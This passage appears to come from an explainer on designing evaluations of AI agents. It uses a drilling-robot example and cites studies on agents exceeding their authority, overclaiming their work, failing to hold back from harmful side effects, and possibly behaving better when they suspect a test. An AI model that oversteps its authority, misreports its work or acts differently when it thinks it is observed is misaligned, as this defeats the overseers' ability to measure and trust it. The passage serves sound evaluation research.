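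If the tester states in the prompt that fast drilling cuts the sensor's power, the test measures whether the robot follows a warning. But if that information isn't available anywhere, a robot that avoids the power cut is lucky. The tester could put the wiring diagram in a file that the robot can open, then repeat some runs with the warning in the prompt to see how much it changes the robot's behavior.

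Wording can also have unexpected effects. In Lin and colleagues' experiment with missing records, agents acted less often when the requester claimed that someone had already checked the record and found it satisfactory. They acted in 6 to 10 of the 43 cases with this claim, compared with 20 to 23 without it.

A test result applies to the combination of a model and its harness, the software that runs it as an agent. Qu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded its authority in 1.1% of runs in a harness that asks before continuing and in 27.7% of runs in a more permissive one.

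#### Recognizing a test

A model may behave better when it suspects a test. Anthropic reports some concerning hints related to this in Opus 4.8. Smyth and colleagues tried to reduce the risk with neutral prompts and the command-line programs that customers use. They argue that if models overclaim more when they think nobody is watching, the true rates of overclaiming are higher than the measured rates.

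The paired design helps if an agent is equally suspicious of both versions, since a small shift in behavior in both leaves the difference between them roughly the same. It doesn't help if suspicion makes the agent behave perfectly in both. A sensor wired to the drill's circuit might also look like a trap, which would make only that version seem suspicious. To reduce that risk, a tester could take tasks from real work and change only the detail that determines whether the agent can still observe the results.

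#### Incompetence that looks like recklessness

A robot may drill fast because it can't interpret a wiring diagram. To check, the tester can ask it in a separate session whether fast drilling would disable the sensor. A robot that answers correctly but still drills fast has failed to use what it knows. Lin and colleagues found a gap of this kind in three of their agents, which judged proposed actions correctly at least 95% of the time but succeeded in at most 52% of the same cases when they had to gather the evidence and act themselves. Some of that gap reflects the greater difficulty of the longer task rather than recklessness.

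Incompetence can also make an agent look safe. A robot that can't operate the drill will never cut the sensor's power. Liu and colleagues therefore also calculate how often an agent correctly holds back, using only the pairs where it completed the task it was supposed to do. Even then, the median agent failed to hold back 41% of the time. Similarly, a tester would count the drilling robot's caution on the shared circuit only for tasks where it drilled a good hole quickly when the sensor ran on a battery.
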